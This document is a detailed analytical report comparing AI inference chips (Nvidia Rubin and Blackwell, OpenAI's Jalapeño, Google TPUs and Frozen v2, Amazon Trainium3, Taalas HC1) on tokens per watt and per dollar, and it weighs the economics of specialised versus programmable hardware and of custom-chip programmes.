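In July, the cloud company CoreWeave reported that a rack of Nvidia's new Rubin GPUs, the Vera Rubin NVL72, produced 10 times as many tokens per megawatt as a Blackwell rack, the GB200 NVL72. CoreWeave rents out Nvidia GPUs, and Nvidia has invested in it. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) compared CoreWeave's Rubin results with other Blackwell runs of the same model, DeepSeek R1, on the test with 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out.

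| Tokens per second for each user | Rubin's lead over GB200, 2025 software | Rubin's lead over GB300, July 2026 software |
|---|---|---|
| 100 or fewer | Under 3 times at the slow end | About 2 times |
| 150 | About 10 times | Between 2 and 4 times |
| 200 | About 6 times | About 4 times |
| 300 | GB200 can't reach this speed | 5.4 times |
| 350 | GB200 can't reach this speed | GB300 can't reach this speed |

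CoreWeave's tenfold lead for Rubin was measured at the speed that favours Rubin most, against a rival rack running year-old software. A buyer choosing between the two racks in July would have got the July software with either, and would have seen a lead of two to four times at most speeds. The comparison with 2025 software has some justification, because Rubin's own software is still young and will improve.

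Rubin's 5.4-fold lead at 300 tokens a second arises instead because the GB300 is at the very end of its curve, where it serves so few users at once that its output has collapsed. Ratios taken at the highest speed a weaker chip can reach are nearly always very large.

Ibarra and colleagues also had to recalculate their own Blackwell figures before making this comparison. For systems that run prefill and decode on separate GPUs, InferenceX had divided output tokens by the power of the decode GPUs alone, while CoreWeave included the power of both groups. If a third of the GPUs do prefill, leaving them out makes the system look 50% more efficient.

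Nvidia later ran AgentX itself and reported that Rubin produced up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300 at 160 tokens a second per user on DeepSeek V4 Pro. SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed the result. ServeTheHome's description of Nvidia's Hot Chips conference slides shows the lead growing from 10 times to 30 as interactivity rises. Some of the larger lead is probably real, because long sessions on a large model should suit Rubin, which has more memory and reads it 2.8 times as fast. Some of it may again arise because the GB300 is close to the highest speed per user it can reach.

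### Jalapeño against Blackwell

OpenAI published results for its Jalapeño chip on 25 August. It ran three open models on the InferenceX test with 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, and compared Jalapeño with Nvidia's Blackwell at each chip's peak output. The figures count prompt and answer tokens together and divide by rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. Multiplying each figure by the rated power in kilowatts gives the output of one package.

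| Model (Nvidia chip) | Tokens/s per kW, Jalapeño | Tokens/s per kW, Nvidia | Tokens/s per package, Jalapeño | Tokens/s per package, Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B (GB200) | 85,448 | 44,960 | 59,800 | 54,000 |
| DeepSeek R1 (GB300) | 19,641 | 11,781 | 13,700 | 16,500 |
| Kimi K2.5 (GB300) | 18,195 | 11,862 | 12,700 | 16,600 |

Per kilowatt, Jalapeño produces 1.9 times as many tokens as the GB300 on GPT-OSS, 1.7 times as many on DeepSeek R1 and 1.5 times as many on Kimi K2.5. Per package, Jalapeño leads only on GPT-OSS, by about 11%. The GB300 is about 20% ahead on DeepSeek R1 and 30% ahead on Kimi K2.5 because it draws twice the power.

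A company that has plenty of packages but little power should prefer Jalapeño, and one that has plenty of power but few packages should prefer the GB300. The DeepSeek result has the same proportions as chips A and B earlier in the report, so Jalapeño becomes the better buy once a kilowatt-year is worth $2,500. For the Kimi result, the same calculation puts that threshold at about $4,300. Both thresholds assume that the two chips cost the same, and they fall if OpenAI pays less for Jalapeño.

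Rated power only approximates the power the chips used, and OpenAI gives a measured draw (550 watts at most) only for Jalapeño. If the GB300 ran at its full 1,400 watts, Jalapeño's lead on DeepSeek R1 was at least 2.1 times. If the GB300 also ran about a fifth below its rating, the lead was the reported 1.7 times.

Counting the rest of the rack shifts the result in the other direction. According to SemiAnalysis' report on Jalapeño, 128 of the chips and their host computers together draw about 160 kilowatts, or 1,250 watts per chip. The last row of the table below adds 15% for cooling and other losses, which is the middle of the IEA's range for efficient sites.

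| Power counted | Watts per Jalapeño | Tokens/s per kW, DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured draw of the chip | 550 at most | 25,000 or more |
| Rated power of the chip | 700 | 19,641 |
| Chip's share of the racks | 1,250 | 11,000 |
| Chip's share of the site | About 1,440 | 9,600 |

The same chip doing the same work is 2.6 times as efficient by the first measure as by the last. If a GB300 rack with 72 GPUs draws 140 kilowatts, or about 1,940 watts per GPU, it would produce about 8,500 tokens a second per kilowatt, and Jalapeño's lead would fall from 67% to about 30%. OpenAI needs more Jalapeños than GB300s for the same output, and each Jalapeño needs its share of processors and switches.

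SemiAnalysis counted power at the grid and still put Jalapeño ahead of every other chip on its chart. Its comparison allowed the rival chips to use speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together, though Jalapeño didn't use it yet. OpenAI's published comparison left speculative decoding off for all the chips. GPU operators normally turn it on, so OpenAI's ratios don't reflect Blackwell's best performance.

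The reported ratios are largest at high speeds. On DeepSeek R1, the GB300 reached at most 169 tokens a second per user, while Jalapeño reached 700. OpenAI reports that at 169 tokens a second, Jalapeño produced 104 times as many tokens per kilowatt as the GB300. The GB300 is at the end of its curve at that speed, as it was against Rubin. On GPT-OSS, SemiAnalysis identifies the matching GB200 point as a run handling one request at a time. No operator would fill a data centre with GPUs working this way. Still, the ratio means that OpenAI could sell very fast answers at a price Blackwell can't approach, which is valuable if enough customers pay extra for speed.

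SemiAnalysis watched the InferenceX runs in OpenAI's lab and confirmed that the models scored as well on school maths problems as on Nvidia chips. But OpenAI supplied the numbers, and SemiAnalysis hadn't run its full set of tests or seen any AgentX result. It also noted that the models were no longer the best open ones, and newer, larger models take more work to get running on a new chip. OpenAI says the lead was wider on its own top models but gives no figures.

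Some changes since the tests will have helped Jalapeño. The tests used the first version of the silicon, and a revised version then in production was expected to deliver about 25% more performance per watt. Software changes had more than doubled output at some speeds in under two weeks.

### Jalapeño against Rubin

SemiAnalysis considers Rubin the right chip to compare with Jalapeño. Both designs went to the factory within about a month of each other in late 2025, and both use HBM4, the newest generation of HBM. When SemiAnalysis compared Jalapeño's DeepSeek R1 results with CoreWeave's July figures for Rubin, Jalapeño produced more output tokens per megawatt, even though only Rubin was using speculative decoding. The two chips were almost equal in output tokens per dollar.

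SemiAnalysis expects Jalapeño to improve a good deal once it uses speculative decoding, which it estimates cuts the cost of a token three- to fivefold. But Rubin will improve too. CoreWeave ran its tests on a pre-production rack, and SemiAnalysis hadn't verified them. Rubin was already reaching customers in August, when OpenAI had only engineering samples of Jalapeño and planned to build most of its chips late in 2027.

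The specifications don't suggest a large gap. The revised Jalapeño can do 13.4 quadrillion four-bit operations a second at 700 watts, or about 19 trillion per watt. A Rubin processor die does 17.5 quadrillion at 900 to 1,150 watts, depending on how the buyer configures it, or 15 to 19 trillion per watt. In its low-power configuration, Rubin matches Jalapeño's peak arithmetic per watt, so any real lead has to come from memory, keeping more of the chip busy or better software.

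The published figures for Jalapeño and Rubin are not directly comparable. OpenAI reports 12,258 tokens a second per kilowatt for Jalapeño on DeepSeek R1, at 169 tokens a second per user. Ibarra and colleagues report 96,446 tokens a second per megawatt for Rubin, or about 96 per kilowatt, at 300 tokens a second per user. Most of this 127-fold gap comes from differences in measurement. Jalapeño's figure counts the prompt as well as the answer, which multiplies it by about nine, and uses rated power instead of site power, which roughly doubles it. The remaining factor of seven compares Jalapeño at 169 tokens a second per user with Rubin at 300.

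AgentX would be a better test than either company's preferred one because it reflects the work both chips are meant for. SemiAnalysis has since published Rubin results on AgentX, with a headline figure of 67 times better performance per dollar. The headline doesn't specify the rival chip or the speed, so readers can't compare that figure with those above.

### What Google and Amazon published

Google's seventh-generation TPU, called TPUv7 or Ironwood, entered InferenceX in September. According to SemiAnalysis' *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026), it delivered up to 50% more tokens per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300 on Qwen3.5, an open model with 397 billion weights. All the chips used 8-bit numbers and ran without speculative decoding or separate groups of chips for prefill and decode. These settings make the hardware comparison close to like-for-like, but few operators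 would run a large service with them.

In November, Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026) reported the AgentX results for four models in *The Iron(wood) Throne*. They calculated what an outside customer would pay.

| Model | Number format on the TPU | TPUv7's tokens per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 8-bit | 1.2 to 2.7 times those of B200, B300 and AMD's MI355X at 8 bits; behind Nvidia at 4 bits |
| Qwen3.5 | 8-bit | Ahead of GB300 at 8 bits; level with GB300 at 4 bits |
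| Kimi K3 | 4-bit weights | Competitive with GB300; 1.15 to 2.5 times those of GB200, B200, B300 and MI355X |
| Muse Spark Open | 4-bit weights | Competitive, though Meta designed the model around GPUs |

Nvidia's chips beat the TPU on GLM-5.2 if they are allowed to use four-bit numbers while the TPU uses eight-bit ones. Shan and colleagues say the four-bit format makes the model's answers worse, but they don't say by how much, which a buyer needs to know. In Rolfes' example, where each failure costs $17 of staff time, a fall in the success rate from 90% to a little over 88% would cancel the benefit of halving the token price.

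Nvidia responded to the Qwen3.5 result by having engineers and AI agents work on it at night and over weekends. According to Shan and colleagues, the TPU still delivered 1.64 times as many tokens per dollar across most of the curve as Nvidia's first new submission, which used the GB300 at four bits, although they claim only parity in their summary. They think Nvidia could regain a slight lead at four bits, but not at eight bits on some models.

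Amazon's Trainium3 followed on 27 November. Chen and colleagues found that it delivered more tokens per dollar on AgentX than every other accelerator except Rubin, at every interactivity level they measured. It was weaker on time to first token. They attribute part of the advantage to Amazon's very cheap supply chain and part to the design.

These results concern money, and a lead per dollar doesn't imply a lead per watt. A tester can convert one into the other:

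lead per watt = lead per dollar × (cost per hour ÷ rival's cost per hour) ÷ (power ÷ rival's power)

Suppose a custom chip produces 1.5 times as many tokens per dollar as a GPU and costs 60% as much per hour. It produces 90% as many tokens per hour as the GPU. If it draws three-quarters of the GPU's power, it produces 1.2 times as many tokens per watt. If it draws the same power, it produces 10% fewer tokens per watt, and a company short of electricity would be better off with the GPU despite the higher cost.

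SemiAnalysis put cost first in its results for TPUv7 and Trainium3. In August it said that Jalapeño had beaten every Google chip it had been able to test, but it gave no per-watt figure for the TPU. The InferenceX site can also display tokens per megawatt, so a buyer with a particular model in mind can check those figures before relying on the results per dollar. Until someone carefully compares the chips on tokens per watt, the TPU and Trainium results are evidence that custom chips save money but only weak evidence for premise 4.

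### Huang's challenge

In April, Huang told Patel that Nvidia had "the highest tokens per watt architecture in the world" and the best performance for its total cost of ownership, which is everything a chip costs over its life. He complained that rivals made large claims but wouldn't submit to InferenceMAX. "TPU won't come, Trainium won't come," he said, and he invited Amazon to prove the 40% advantage it advertised for Trainium.

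He had a fair case on the public evidence of the time. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX v2* had found that Nvidia's GPUs used much less energy per token than AMD's on every workload, with power counted across the whole site. But the benchmark included no custom chips at that point, so it hadn't compared Nvidia with its strongest rivals.

All three have since entered, and the claim about cost has held up less well than Huang expected. Trainium3 beat every Blackwell system per dollar, and TPUv7 beat some or all of them on three of the four models tested. Nvidia's Rubin still came first on the test that included Trainium3.

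The claim about watts failed for Blackwell in August, when Jalapeño produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as many tokens per rated kilowatt. The claim is unsettled for Rubin. Jalapeño beat Rubin's first published results, but those came from a pre-production rack running an old model. Nvidia's later figures come from long agent sessions, which Jalapeño hadn't run when OpenAI announced it.

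## Deciding how closely to fit a chip to a model

OpenAI designed Jalapeño to work with all large language models, according to the announcement quoted in *The ASIC-GPU Standoff*, from the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives. A chip designed for one company's models, or for a single model, could produce more tokens per watt, but a smaller change in AI would make it useless. Designers have to choose how closely to fit a chip to particular models years before they know which models it will run.

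| Chip | What the designer fixes | Reported gain | What would make it useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmable GPU (Nvidia, AMD) | Little beyond matrix units and memory sizes | Baseline | Almost nothing, though some models would run slowly |
| Tensor processor (Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium) | Arithmetic on large matrices | Up to 1.5 times a Blackwell GPU's tokens per dollar on one model; no careful test per watt | Models that do little large-matrix arithmetic |
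| Inference-only chip (Jalapeño) | The same, with memory and network sized for running language models | 1.5 to 1.9 times Blackwell's tokens per rated kilowatt | Models that keep training while they answer |
| Chip with one architecture built in (Google's Frozen v2) | The layout of one family of models | 6 to 10 times a TPU's tokens per watt (projection) | A new layout |
| Chip with the weights built in (Taalas's HC1) | One trained model | Ten times the speed of a Cerebras system at a tenth of the power (maker's claim) | A better model |

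The gains have different baselines, and only the first two come from tests of working chips against rivals. The largest claimed gains are in the last two rows, which have the weakest evidence.

### Google's Frozen v2

A model's architecture is the number of layers, the sizes of the matrices and the order of the operations. Training then sets the weights. In July, The Information's *Google Plans New ‘Frozen’ Chip to Run Its AI Models* reported that Google is working on a chip, informally named Frozen v2, with the architecture of its Gemini model built in. Employees on the project projected that the unfinished chip could serve 6 to 10 times as many tokens per unit of power as Google's newest TPU, according to two unnamed people.

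Google could still load new weights, so a retrained Gemini would run on the chip if the model's layout stayed the same. The Decoder's *Google's "Frozen v2" chip reportedly bakes Gemini's architecture directly into silicon* reports that Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, initially proposed building in the weights too. Google dropped that idea because each chip would have run only one version of Gemini and gone out of date too quickly. It hasn't decided how much of the layout to fix. It plans to deploy Frozen v2 from 2028, in smaller numbers than its TPUs, mainly to ease its own shortage of computing power.

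Quartz (2026) attributes the expected gain to doing fewer calculations and moving data shorter distances. Removing overhead alone could hardly produce a sixfold gain. By the formula in the energy section, 83% of a TPU's energy would have to be avoidable overhead, and the TPU's design has already eliminated much of the waste in a GPU.

Memory offers more room for savings. *Google's 'Frozen V2' TPU hardwires SRAM onto silicon* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the chip would use SRAM, the fast memory on the processor itself, and do without the packaging that joins a processor to HBM. The hypothetical machine with 50 users and short contexts spent 1.14 joules per token on arithmetic and HBM. If every memory read took as little energy as an A100 core uses to read its own memory, the total would fall to about 0.32 joules, a gain of 3.5 times. The rest of the gain would have to come from shorter numbers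 or lower-energy arithmetic.

SRAM takes up far more silicon per byte than HBM, though. Google's Ironwood TPU has 128 megabytes of it for its matrix and vector units, so the invented model's 400 gigabytes of weights would fill the SRAM of about 3,000 Ironwoods. Frozen v2 would need much more SRAM per chip, much smaller weights or a very large number of chips. In the Sequoia podcast interview *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis, said that chips relying on SRAM, such as those from Cerebras and Groq, have great difficulty with very large models and long contexts, which are the conditions under which coding agents work.

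### A model cast in transistors

Taalas, a Toronto start-up, has built the kind of chip that Google abandoned. Its HC1 has the 8 billion weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B wired permanently into its circuits, so it never fetches them from HBM. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Taalas's co-founder Bajic argues that slow answers and high costs are the two main barriers to wider use of AI.

CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026) reports claims that the HC1 is about ten times as fast as a Cerebras chip, costs a twentieth as much to build and draws a tenth of the power. But the HC1's 17,000 tokens a second is the speed for one user, as heise's *AI inference cast in silicon* makes clear, and rival chips produce most of their output by serving many users at once. The claims therefore don't show how the HC1 compares in tokens per joule on a busy service. The Kaitchup's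 *Taalas HC1* calls the chip 13 times cheaper than Cerebras, but it compares $0.0075 per million tokens, apparently a production cost, with the $0.10 price that Cerebras charges customers.

Willison's *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* (2026) points out that Taalas showed the HC1 in February 2026 with a model from July 2024. Taalas had also compressed the weights to three and six bits, which tends to make answers worse. Later chips may come out sooner after their models. Channel Insider's *AMD to Acquire Taalas, Expand AI Inference Roadmap* reports that Taalas expects to turn a new model into a finished chip in about two months, because only a few of the chip's layers have to change. Owners can also adjust the built-in model a little with low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights that the chip keeps in ordinary memory.

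Model size is a harder problem. At 8 billion weights per chip, DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion weights, would take 84 chips, and Kimi K3 would take 350. Denser chips would lower these counts, but the owner would still have to throw the whole set away when a better model came out. Taalas has simulated a multi-chip version of DeepSeek R1 but has not shown one running. It expects the system to write 12,000 tokens a second for each user at 7.6 cents per million tokens.

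SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports that AMD agreed on 6 August to buy Taalas. Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* (2026) judges that AMD is buying Taalas for its two-month cycle as much as for its chip, as AI tools make new chip designs much cheaper. AMD plans to combine the technology with its own GPUs instead of replacing them.

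### How long a narrow chip has to last

MBI Deep Dives gives the usual objection to chips like these, which is that AI has generally moved on from the work they were designed for by the time they reach a data centre, while a GPU can run whatever the labs invent next. Google's engineers estimate that it takes two to three years to design, manufacture and deploy an accelerator.

OpenAI says it took Jalapeño from initial design to tape-out, when a finished design goes to the factory, in nine months. Fast design shortens only the first part of the wait for chips. Most of them are due in late 2027, more than two and a half years after design work began.

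A short life can still pay if the gain is large enough. Take two chips that each cost $35,000 and draw 0.7 kilowatts, the figures for chip B earlier (at $7,000 a year for five years). The general one stays useful for five years and the narrow one for *L* years. With *V* as the value of a kilowatt-year, the narrow chip has to produce at least this many times the general chip's output:

(35,000 ÷ *L* + 0.7*V*) ÷ (7,000 + 0.7*V*)

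| Useful life of the narrow chip | Gain needed with ordinary electricity (*V* = $700) | Gain needed where power is very scarce (*V* = $10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| 2 years | 2.4 times | 1.8 times |
| 1 year | 4.7 times | 3.0 times |
| 6 months | 9.4 times | 5.5 times |

A chip that gains 50% has to last more than three years to pay for itself at ordinary electricity prices, while one that gains sixfold can do so in a year. Scarce power favors narrow chips, because the cost of replacing them matters less when each kilowatt is worth more. The table slightly understates the value of narrow chips because it ignores the value a GPU also loses as it ages. It also leaves out the cost of design, which is low per chip only when many chips are made.

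A chip's useful life depends on what the designer fixed in hardware. Dylan Patel told Sequoia that the AI ability available per watt has been rising about 40-fold a year, mostly through better models. A chip with the weights built in can't benefit from better models, and it has to compete with next year's smaller model running on ordinary chips. At that rate, a tenfold lead disappears in about seven and a half months. The estimate is rough, and a customer whose task never changes might be happy to keep the old model for years.

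A chip with only the architecture built in is safer, because it can still run new weights, which provide some of the improvement in a new model. Google also controls when Gemini's layout changes, so it can keep a layout for an extra year to get full use out of its chips, though it would give up whatever a new layout offered. An outside customer would not have that control, which is one reason The Decoder doubts that Google will sell Frozen v2.

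### Huang's case for programmability

Jensen Huang said in his April interview with Patel that better factories improve chips by only about 25% a year, and that gains of 10 or 100 times come from changing the algorithm. A programmable chip lets researchers try a new algorithm at once. His examples of such changes were a new attention mechanism, models that mix attention with a different way of remembering text, and models that combine word-by-word generation with the diffusion method that image generators use.

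Huang's evidence is the step from Nvidia's Hopper GPUs to Blackwell. He put the improvement in energy efficiency at 50 times, while the transistors improved by about 75%, which leaves a factor of almost 29 for everything else. That factor includes new hardware, such as Blackwell's larger groups of linked GPUs, so it doesn't measure what programmability contributed. Dylan Patel (not the Patel who interviewed Huang) puts the improvement on the DeepSeek model at about 30 times. Both estimates probably compare each chip at a favourable point on its curve, as the tenfold claims for Rubin did.

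Huang's claim about where progress comes from is better supported. Dylan Patel also credits changes to models with more of the recent gains than hardware or low-level software. But that doesn't mean only GPUs can deliver those gains. According to Patel, Anthropic does most of its training on TPUs, and it has led or tied the frontier for much of 2026. A lab needs a chip that can run the next good idea, and so far those ideas have usually been new arrangements of large matrix calculations.

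Nvidia has also moved towards more specialised chips. It recently added technology from Groq, whose chips answer faster but produce less total output, and plans to bring it into CUDA. Huang said some customers will now pay far more for a quick reply, which was not true a couple of years ago. He also said Nvidia had simulated other designs and found them worse. His explanation implies that the right degree of specialisation depends on what customers will pay for, which can change in two years.

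### What five generations of TPUs show

*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) provides the longest record of a specialised design. Jouppi and his colleagues are engineers at Google, which sells TPUs, but the paper gives enough detail for a reader to check much of the argument.

TPU v2 was well under way in May 2016 and went into service a year later. The Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, appeared at a conference in December 2017. Fifteen months after that, Transformers made up 21% of Google's AI workload. They now make up 74%, and recurrent networks, an older design for language, have almost disappeared from it. Google therefore built the TPU before the architecture that now dominates its workload existed, and the same block diagram still describes every training TPU up to Ironwood.

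Several things have stayed fixed:

- two large cores per chip
- systolic arrays for matrix arithmetic
- HBM as the main memory
- software control over what goes into on-chip memory
- direct links between chips
- number formats that favour a wide range over precision

Most of the changes have been increases in size. The matrix units went from two arrays of 128 by 128 to four of 256 by 256, HBM grew from 16 to 192 gigabytes, and the largest linked group grew from 256 chips to 9,216.

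Google also made some parts more general. The vector units, which handle calculations other than matrix multiplication, began with restricted circuits and now have four that can each do any operation. Google built the SparseCores to look up entries in the huge tables behind recommendations and advertising. As those models shrank to a smaller share of the work, engineers used the SparseCores to combine partial results from many chips running Transformers. Together, they take only about 5% of the chip's area and power, so Google would have lost little if it hadn't found a second use.

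Jouppi and colleagues report the peak performance per rated watt of each generation relative to TPU v2. They count eight-bit arithmetic for Ironwood but 16-bit for TPU v2. The last column compares all five generations using 16-bit arithmetic.

| Generation | Year | Peak performance per watt, as reported | The same at 16 bits throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 | 2017 | 1 | 1 |
| TPU v3 | 2018 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
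| TPU v4 | 2021 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| TPU v5p | 2023 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Ironwood | 2025 | 29.3 | 14.7 |

Half of Ironwood's gain comes from using shorter numbers. The rest amounts to about 40% a year over the eight years, or a doubling roughly every two years. Progress was very uneven, with almost none between 2021 and 2023.

Peak arithmetic speed matters less for decode, which depends on how fast the chip reads memory. Ironwood reads HBM ten times as fast as TPU v2 but is rated for about 3.4 times as much power, so memory speed per watt only tripled in eight years, and that improvement came from the memory Google bought from its suppliers.

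The trend makes Frozen v2 somewhat less attractive. James (2026), in *Google reportedly developing 'Frozen v2' chip with Gemini's architecture*, reads the projected lead of 6 to 10 times as a comparison with the latest TPUs, but The Information's wording could also mean the newest TPU when Frozen v2 launches. If James is right and TPUs double in efficiency by 2028, the lead over the TPU that Google could use instead shrinks to 3 to 5 times. A threefold gain would still cover the cost of a chip that stayed useful for about 19 months.

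### The accelerator wall

In *The Accelerator Wall* (2019), Adi Fuchs and David Wentzlaff argued that specialisation gives a one-time gain. In Jouppi and colleagues' summary, most of the benefit after the first couple of generations comes from Moore's Law, the steady shrinking of transistors. If that is right, a company's later custom chips improve mainly because the factory's manufacturing process improves, and any rival can buy from the same factory.

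Jouppi and colleagues answer that TPU supercomputers became 3,600 times as powerful over five generations, at a time when Moore's Law had slowed. The figures in their paper allow a reader to split that number up:

3,600 ≈ 36 (more chips) × 3.4 (more power per chip) × 2 (shorter numbers) × 14.7 (more 16-bit arithmetic per watt)

The first two factors, which multiply to more than 120, come from building bigger machines that use more electricity, so they don't bear on the wall. Using shorter numbers is a design gain, though Nvidia has made the same change. The factor of 14.7 is in dispute, and Jouppi and colleagues don't separate how much of it came from better factories and how much from better design. They describe the later chips as "riding technological breakthroughs" on an unchanged architecture, which sounds closer to Fuchs and Wentzlaff's view than to a rebuttal of it.

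Dally's estimate that better processes explain only a factor of three of Nvidia's gains over 12 years suggests the opposite. But he counted every kind of design change, including the matrix units and short number formats that GPUs lacked in 2012. An inefficient chip has more to gain from such changes, and TPUs had most of them from the start.

### When specialisation stops paying

A mathematical version of the worry comes from Lu (2026), in *Modernizing Amdahl's Law*. Lu imagines a designer dividing a chip's budget between specialised circuits and programmable ones, and uses three quantities:

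- *x* is the share of the budget that goes to specialised circuits.
- *R* is how many times as efficient those circuits are on the work they can do.
- *S* is the share of the work in which extra computing still improves the results. Lu assumes that this work keeps changing and needs programmable circuits.

The time to finish a job, compared with a fully programmable chip, is then

*T* = (1 − *S*) ÷ (1 + (*R* − 1)*x*) + *S* ÷ (1 − *x*)

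The first term is the stable work, which the whole chip can help with. The second is the changing work, which gets slower as the programmable part shrinks. Moving the first sliver of the budget to specialised circuits saves time in proportion to (1 − *S*)(*R* − 1) and costs time in proportion to *S*. Specialisation therefore pays only if

*S* < 1 − 1 ÷ *R*

If circuits are ten times as efficient and half of the job is stable, Lu's formula for the best split gives *x* = 1/6. The stable half then takes 0.5 ÷ 2.5 = 0.2 and the changing half takes 0.5 ÷ (5/6) = 0.6. The whole job takes 0.8 of the original time, so the tenfold advantage speeds it up by only 1.25 times.

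| Changing share of the work (*S*) | Best share for specialised circuits, *R* = 10 | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% | 2.8 times |
| 50% | 17% | 1.25 times |
| 80% | 5% | 1.02 times |
| 90% or more | None | None |

With *R* between 1.5 and 1.9, Jalapeño's reported range, the limit on *S* is only 33–47%.

Two of Lu's assumptions make the result look worse for AI companies than it is. One is that any work worth scaling up must run on programmable circuits. Matrix multiplication is a counterexample, because the labs keep wanting more of it and the operation never changes. Lu partly accepts this, and attributes the TPU's success to specialising in matrix arithmetic in general instead of a particular model.

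The other assumption is that specialised circuits sit idle while the programmable ones work. That is often true inside one chip, but a company with thousands of chips can send each kind the jobs that suit it and keep them all busy. The time then becomes *S* + (1 − *S*) ÷ *R*, which is less than 1 for any *S* below 100%. With *S* at 90% and *R* at 10, where under Lu's model the best design has no specialised circuits, a mixed fleet would finish in 0.91 of the time. The mixed fleet is worthwhile if that 9% saving covers the cost of designing another chip.

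Companies are combining programmable and specialised chips. Google intends Frozen v2 to work beside its TPUs. AMD (2026) has announced a system in which its GPUs process the prompts and Cerebras chips generate the answers. The programmable GPUs handle most of the traffic, and the specialised Cerebras chips handle the step where speed is most valuable.

### Models shaped to fit the chip

Labs design chips to fit models, and they also choose a model's dimensions to suit the chips they own.

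Many large models are mixtures of experts, which contain many small sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token. The best size for an expert depends on the chip. On a systolic array 256 units wide, a matrix 320 numbers wide needs two passes and fills only 62.5% of the array on average, so a designer who knows this picks 256 or 512. A different size might be best on a GPU, whose matrix units are much smaller.

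According to Dylan Patel, the Chinese company DeepSeek sized the experts in its V3 model for Nvidia's Hopper and those in V4 for Blackwell and a Huawei chip. He considers TPUs excellent chips but says that they run DeepSeek's models badly, and that other models run well on TPUs and badly on Nvidia's chips. Google fits each Gemini model to a particular TPU, so the model performs poorly on older TPUs.

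How the chips are connected matters as well. Nvidia connects 72 GPUs through switches, so any of them can reach any other directly. A TPU group has thousands of chips and no switches, so data often has to pass through other chips. Patel thinks that OpenAI's models, which use a smaller part of the model for each token, would be a poor match for TPUs, and that Anthropic's and Google's models might be a poor match for training on GPUs.

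The published tests suggest a smaller penalty than this. On Muse Spark Open, which Meta designed around GPUs, Google's TPUv7 was still competitive per dollar. But none of the four models in those November results came from DeepSeek, so Patel's main example remains untested.

Patel argues that doubling the efficiency of the model, the software and the chip separately gives an 8-fold gain, but designing all three together can give a 100-fold gain. He offered no measurement for the larger number. If he is broadly right, a test on open models can mislead in either direction. Most open models come from labs that use GPUs, which favors Nvidia. Patel's argument also fits OpenAI's statement that Jalapeño's lead was wider on OpenAI's own models, since the company can shape those to the chip.

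A company that develops both the chip and the model also saves time. Jouppi and colleagues point out that Google's engineers can tune models for a new TPU before it is released, while outside developers have to wait for a merchant chip to come out. This gives Google a head start of months with each generation.

When a chip and a model are closely fitted, each limits the choice of the other. Patel thinks the "CUDA moat" comes mostly from this effect. Companies that rent out open models buy Nvidia's chips because the models' dimensions suit them, even though AI can now write the software for other chips. A lab that ties its models to its own accelerator is limited in the same way. It can't easily rent a different chip in a shortage, and changing the model may waste the chips it already has.

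Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at Google, described the danger for research in a 2020 essay, *The Hardware Lottery*. An idea wins the lottery when it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is the best idea. Neural networks lost for decades, until researchers found that GPUs were good at the arithmetic these networks need.

A lab whose chip is built for one kind of model could reject a better design without realizing it. Suppose a new kind of model needs 30% less arithmetic than a Transformer, but the shapes of its matrices keep only half of the chip's units busy, while a Transformer keeps them all busy. On that chip the new model takes 1.4 times as long (0.7 ÷ 0.5), and a researcher comparing costs would drop it. OpenAI is partly protected because Jalapeño doesn't do training, so its researchers still try out new designs on GPUs. But if a design that didn't suit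 Jalapeño succeeded, OpenAI would have to serve it on GPUs until a suitable chip was ready.

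## Working out whether a company's own chip pays

A company that designs its own chip spends most of the money before it has a working chip. It earns that money back only by using the chip in place of something it would otherwise have bought. The calculation therefore needs the fixed cost, which is the same for ten chips or a million, and the saving on each chip used.

### What goes into the cost

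The first cost to count is the design team. If 300 engineers cost $600,000 a year each, including pay, shares and design software, the total is $360 million over two years. Budgets that count only salaries are far too low. Broadcom (2026) reported $2.9 billion of research and development spending in the quarter to 2 August, and 46% of it was pay in shares.

The team licenses some of its circuits as ready-made blocks, such as those that drive fast links between chips or connect the processor to HBM. A partner like Broadcom brings its own blocks and recovers their cost through the price of the finished chips.

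The company then pays for the masks, the patterned plates a factory uses to print each layer of a chip. Reuters reported in February 2025 that a typical tape-out costs tens of millions of dollars and that the first finished chips take about six months to come back. If they don't work, the company has to find the fault and pay for another tape-out.

Software needs as much attention as the hardware, and the work continues after launch because every new model needs tuned code. According to the same Reuters report, which cited people who know chip budgets, one version of a chip in a large programme costs about $500 million, and software and surrounding equipment could double that.

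Failed and late versions are the hardest cost to budget for. If each attempt costs $1 billion and has an even chance of producing a usable chip, one usable chip costs $2 billion on average. Gavin Baker thinks a new chip programme needs three generations to become competitive, according to tmfnk's *Invest like the best*, an unofficial summary of his 2025 interview. SemiAnalysis agrees that first-generation chips are generally uncompetitive, but treats Jalapeño as an exception.

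The company pays the design partner's margin on every chip, so it belongs in the price of each chip and not in the fixed cost.

### The break-even volume

A custom chip may do less work than the merchant chip it replaces, so the saving depends on how many it takes to do the same job:

merchant chips replaced at break-even = fixed cost ÷ (merchant price − own cost per chip × own chips per merchant chip)

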